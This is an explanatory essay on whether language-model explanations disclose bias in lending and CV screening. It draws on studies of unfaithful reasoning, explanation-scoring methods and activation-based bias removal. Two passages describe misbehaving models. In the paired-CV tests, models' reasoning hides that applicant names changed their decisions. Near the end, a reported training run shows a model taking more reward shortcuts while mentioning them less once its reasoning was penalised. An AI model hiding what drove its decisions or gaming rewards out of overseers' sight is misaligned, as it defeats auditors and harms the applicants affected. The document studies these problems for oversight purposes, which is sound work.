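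Researchers often compare such models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a random negative one. In a test on heart disease, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.843 for an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input, and 0.844 for the best opaque model. On loans from the American platform Lending Club, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that readable models with 10 inputs performed about as well as an opaque model that used nearly nine times as many.

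There is contrary evidence from lending. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of many models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. With such a gain, a bank would rank three to five more pairs of borrowers correctly in every hundred, which could be worth a lot of money. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that a model that adds up separate curves loses accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination.

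Some models that are meant to be readable are also hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says their curves and contour maps are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against common sense. Koike therefore restricts each map to a single smooth hill or dip over two inputs. With 15 such maps, which would still be a lot to send to a refused applicant, the model scored 0.912 on a standard set of income data, compared with 0.929 for an explainable boosting machine with unrestricted maps.

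So readable models seem to lose little accuracy on many tabular datasets, but a lender would have to measure the loss on its own loans and try several methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods with one another on 216 datasets and found no consistent winner for yes-or-no predictions. Rudin suggests that the law could require any company that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. Regulators could then see whether the opaque model is more accurate, and by how much.

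None of this works directly on a CV or a covering letter, which is where companies most want to use language models. The parcel company that rejected Joseph Mensah could have a language model extract his years of managing staff and then apply a printed rule to the number. The extraction could still be biased if the model counted running a night shift as management for a white applicant but not for Mensah, though an auditor would have a specific number to check.

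### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

A language model does a limited amount of calculation before it produces each word. To add up forty bank payments, it may need to write subtotals and build on them. A wrong subtotal then usually leads to a wrong total, so someone who checks the subtotals is checking part of the process that produced the answer.

Judging an application is different because the model can often answer "yes" or "no" as soon as it has read the application. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen CVs with and without reasoning first. They suggest that reasoning is more likely to be faithful on tasks that can't be done without it, and that in CV screening a model can easily produce a plausible justification that omits what mattered. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the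 omission either, because a debt ratio of 38% can support a refusal or an approval.

A bank could make some of the written reasoning necessary for the decision, for example by giving the model Karim's raw transactions instead of her debt ratio. The model would then have to write out the calculation. But it could still go from a ratio of 38% to a refusal without writing down everything that influenced the refusal.

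Karvonen and Marks used real CVs from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every set of instructions told the models not to discriminate. When the instructions also described Meta as the employer, using text from its public careers pages, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points in their direct answers. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned first. It came back when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers had to run that test on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its successor rejected nearly everyone.

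Reasoning first may therefore reduce bias in some conditions, as writing reasons first seemed to do for Liu's judges, but the benefit is fragile. It also did not reveal the bias that remained. Where the gaps were statistically significant, the researchers searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They then looked at 63 CVs on which changing the name had flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, this time with the model's trained reasoning switched on. The reasoning did not mention the name's influence in any of the 63 cases, which suggests that the true rate of disclosure is below about 5%. The instructions against discrimination may have contributed to this, because telling a model to ignore race may also make it less likely to mention race.

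### Searching for a better explanation

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and look for a better explanation of what it did. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that contradicting a faithful explanation should shift the model's answer. If the model refused Karim because of her debts, a hint that her debts are low should make a refusal less likely. The program scores an explanation by the size of this shift, then repeatedly revises both the explanation and the prompt that produced it to raise the score. On three datasets and several models, it consistently improved on ordinary explanations.

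The score is a poor guide to bias because it favors whichever explanation has the largest effect on the answer. Suppose the model has an 80% probability of refusing Karim, which falls to 30% if a hint contradicts the explanation about her debts and to 50% if a hint contradicts an explanation about the mosque. A program choosing between the two will pick the debts, because contradicting that explanation lowers the probability by 50 percentage points rather than 30. The explanation is true and useful, but the bank's letter already gives it, and it leaves out the mosque. Chuang and colleagues also report that their explanations resemble human ones more closely, which they consider an advantage. The resemblance makes the explanations more plausible, but people seldom give race or religion as their reason either.

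### Training models to disclose what influenced them

Developers can instead train a model to report what influenced its answers. To reward accurate reports, they need to know the influences, and the easiest way is to plant them, for example by adding a professor's opinion to a question. The improvement may not carry over to questions without planted influences. One method cited by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary questions.

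The difference would matter to Karim. In the earlier example, biased lenders mentioned religion in 12% of their letters, and a letter that didn't mention it left a 9.0% probability of bias. Raising the rate of mentions by 35 percentage points would reduce that probability to 5.6%, while raising it by 2 points would reduce it only to 8.8%.

The training may transfer poorly because a planted hint stands apart from the question, so a model can learn to report the hint without learning anything about its own decisions. The line about the mosque, by contrast, is an ordinary part of Karim's application. Developers could get more realistic training examples from paired tests, by finding applications where changing the religion flipped the decision and rewarding reasoning that mentions religion's effect. They would still have to choose which attributes to test, and a model trained to disclose the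 effect of religion might not disclose the effect of an accent. A developer with enough of these examples could use them to train the bias out of the decisions themselves.

### Looking inside the model

As a language model reads, it converts the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, use these to check whether the things an explanation mentions had any role in the answer. Another model first picks out the concepts that the explanation cites. The researchers test each one against the activations, and the score is

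faithfulness = cited concepts that pass the test / all cited concepts.

The test depends on the task. One task asks for the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. A model that answers "Sweden" may explain that the director was Ingmar Bergman, and the researchers decode the model's activations into words to see whether Bergman appears there. In another task, the model sorts news articles or legal clauses into categories. To test a concept, the researchers average the activations for texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. The result is a direction that represents the concept. They then remove more and more of that direction and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes.

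The table shows the average scores when the model's answer was correct.

| Model | Two-step questions | News articles | Legal clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 61% | 96% | 56% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 69% | 74% | 53% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 51% | 87% | 95% |

These are small models from 2024, and the larger ones did not generally do better. The 9-billion-parameter model's explanations look excellent on news and mediocre on legal clauses, so a bank could not rely on a score from another task. On the two-step questions, the decoded activations contained the correct intermediate name for only 48% to 65% of correct answers. The models may often have taken a shortcut, such as directly associating *Persona* with Sweden, and then explained the answer with a step they had not used.

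Bhan and colleagues also tried to improve the explanations. They found the direction in the model's activations that separates faithful from unfaithful explanations, and added it as the model wrote. On two-step questions, this made between 9% and 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful by their measure.

They also compared the directions from different tasks, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. In the largest Gemma model, the directions for news and legal clauses had a similarity of up to 0.49, but those for two-step questions and legal clauses had a similarity as low as −0.37. Pushing a model towards faithfulness on one kind of question might therefore make it less faithful on another. Still, the direction from two-step questions could help detect unfaithful explanations of news articles.

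The larger difficulty is that the method tests only what the explanation cites. If Karim's letter cites her debts, and her debts mattered, the letter gets a perfect score even if her religion also mattered. An auditor could add religion to the list of concepts to test, but would need access to the model's activations, which a bank that rents its model from another company usually lacks.

### Removing the influence

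Karvonen and Marks used activations to change the decisions themselves in four models that anyone can download. Instructions against discrimination kept the racial gap below 2 points when the hiring scenario was simple. Adding the description of Meta made all four models biased and raised the gap for Mistral Small from 2 points to 11, again in favour of Black applicants.

To remove it, they compared the models' activations on invented scenarios that differed only in race or gender. The difference between the averages for two groups gives a direction, *u*, for the attribute. For each new application, they then adjusted the activations *v* by the rule

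*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*,

where *v* · *u* measures how far the activations lie along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If applications with Black names averaged 3 on this measure and those with white names averaged 1, the rule would set every application to 2. The model would still read the name, but it would have much less to distinguish the groups by.

The adjustment reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. It also reduced bias when the CVs had no names but mentioned a college, although the researchers had derived the adjustment from different material. Before the adjustment, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Workday's opponents fear the opposite bias, that Morehouse on Derek Mobley's CV counted against him, but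 these models had evidently picked up the same signal.

Most of the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 and 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3. The smaller Gemma 3's score fell by 3.7 points.

This is the most effective remedy here, but it doesn't make explanations more likely to disclose bias. A rationale that never mentions race becomes more accurate because race has nearly stopped affecting the decision. The researchers knew this only because they compared decisions on paired CVs. They tested two races and two genders, so the result doesn't show that the adjustment would work for religion or age. The adjustment also wouldn't close a gap caused by a rule such as requiring five years' experience, which the model could still apply to everyone.

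### What happens when training punishes the mention

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. Google estimated this effect by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at how often the model took shortcuts, which means getting a good mark without properly doing the task, and how often it mentioned them.

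Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

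A bank might put the same kind of pressure on mentions of religion. Its lawyers might not want the word "Muslim" to appear in the reasoning behind a refusal, so they might ask the developers to penalise the word during training. The model could avoid the penalty equally well by ignoring religion or by continuing to use it without mentioning it, and the second would require no change to any decision.

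Google's run concerned shortcuts, and nobody has shown that the figures would be similar for religion. But if training removed every mention of religion, the bank would certainly lose evidence. In the earlier example, a mention raised the probability of bias from 10% to 57%. Without any mentions, the probability would stay at 10% after each letter, and an auditor would have no suspicious phrases to follow up. A simple instruction might have a similar effect, since some models can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Google's models are generally better at this than OpenAI's.

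The bank would do better to penalise differences between decisions. It could give the model Karim's application twice, once with the mosque and once with a church, and apply a penalty of

|*p*(refuse, mosque) − *p*(refuse, church)|,

where *p* is the probability of refusal. The model cannot reduce this penalty by choosing its words more carefully unless the decisions also move closer together. The bank should keep the reasoning out of the grading, so that the model gains nothing by hiding a mention of religion. If one then appears in the reasoning behind a real refusal, the compliance officer can run the paired test on that application before the letter goes out.
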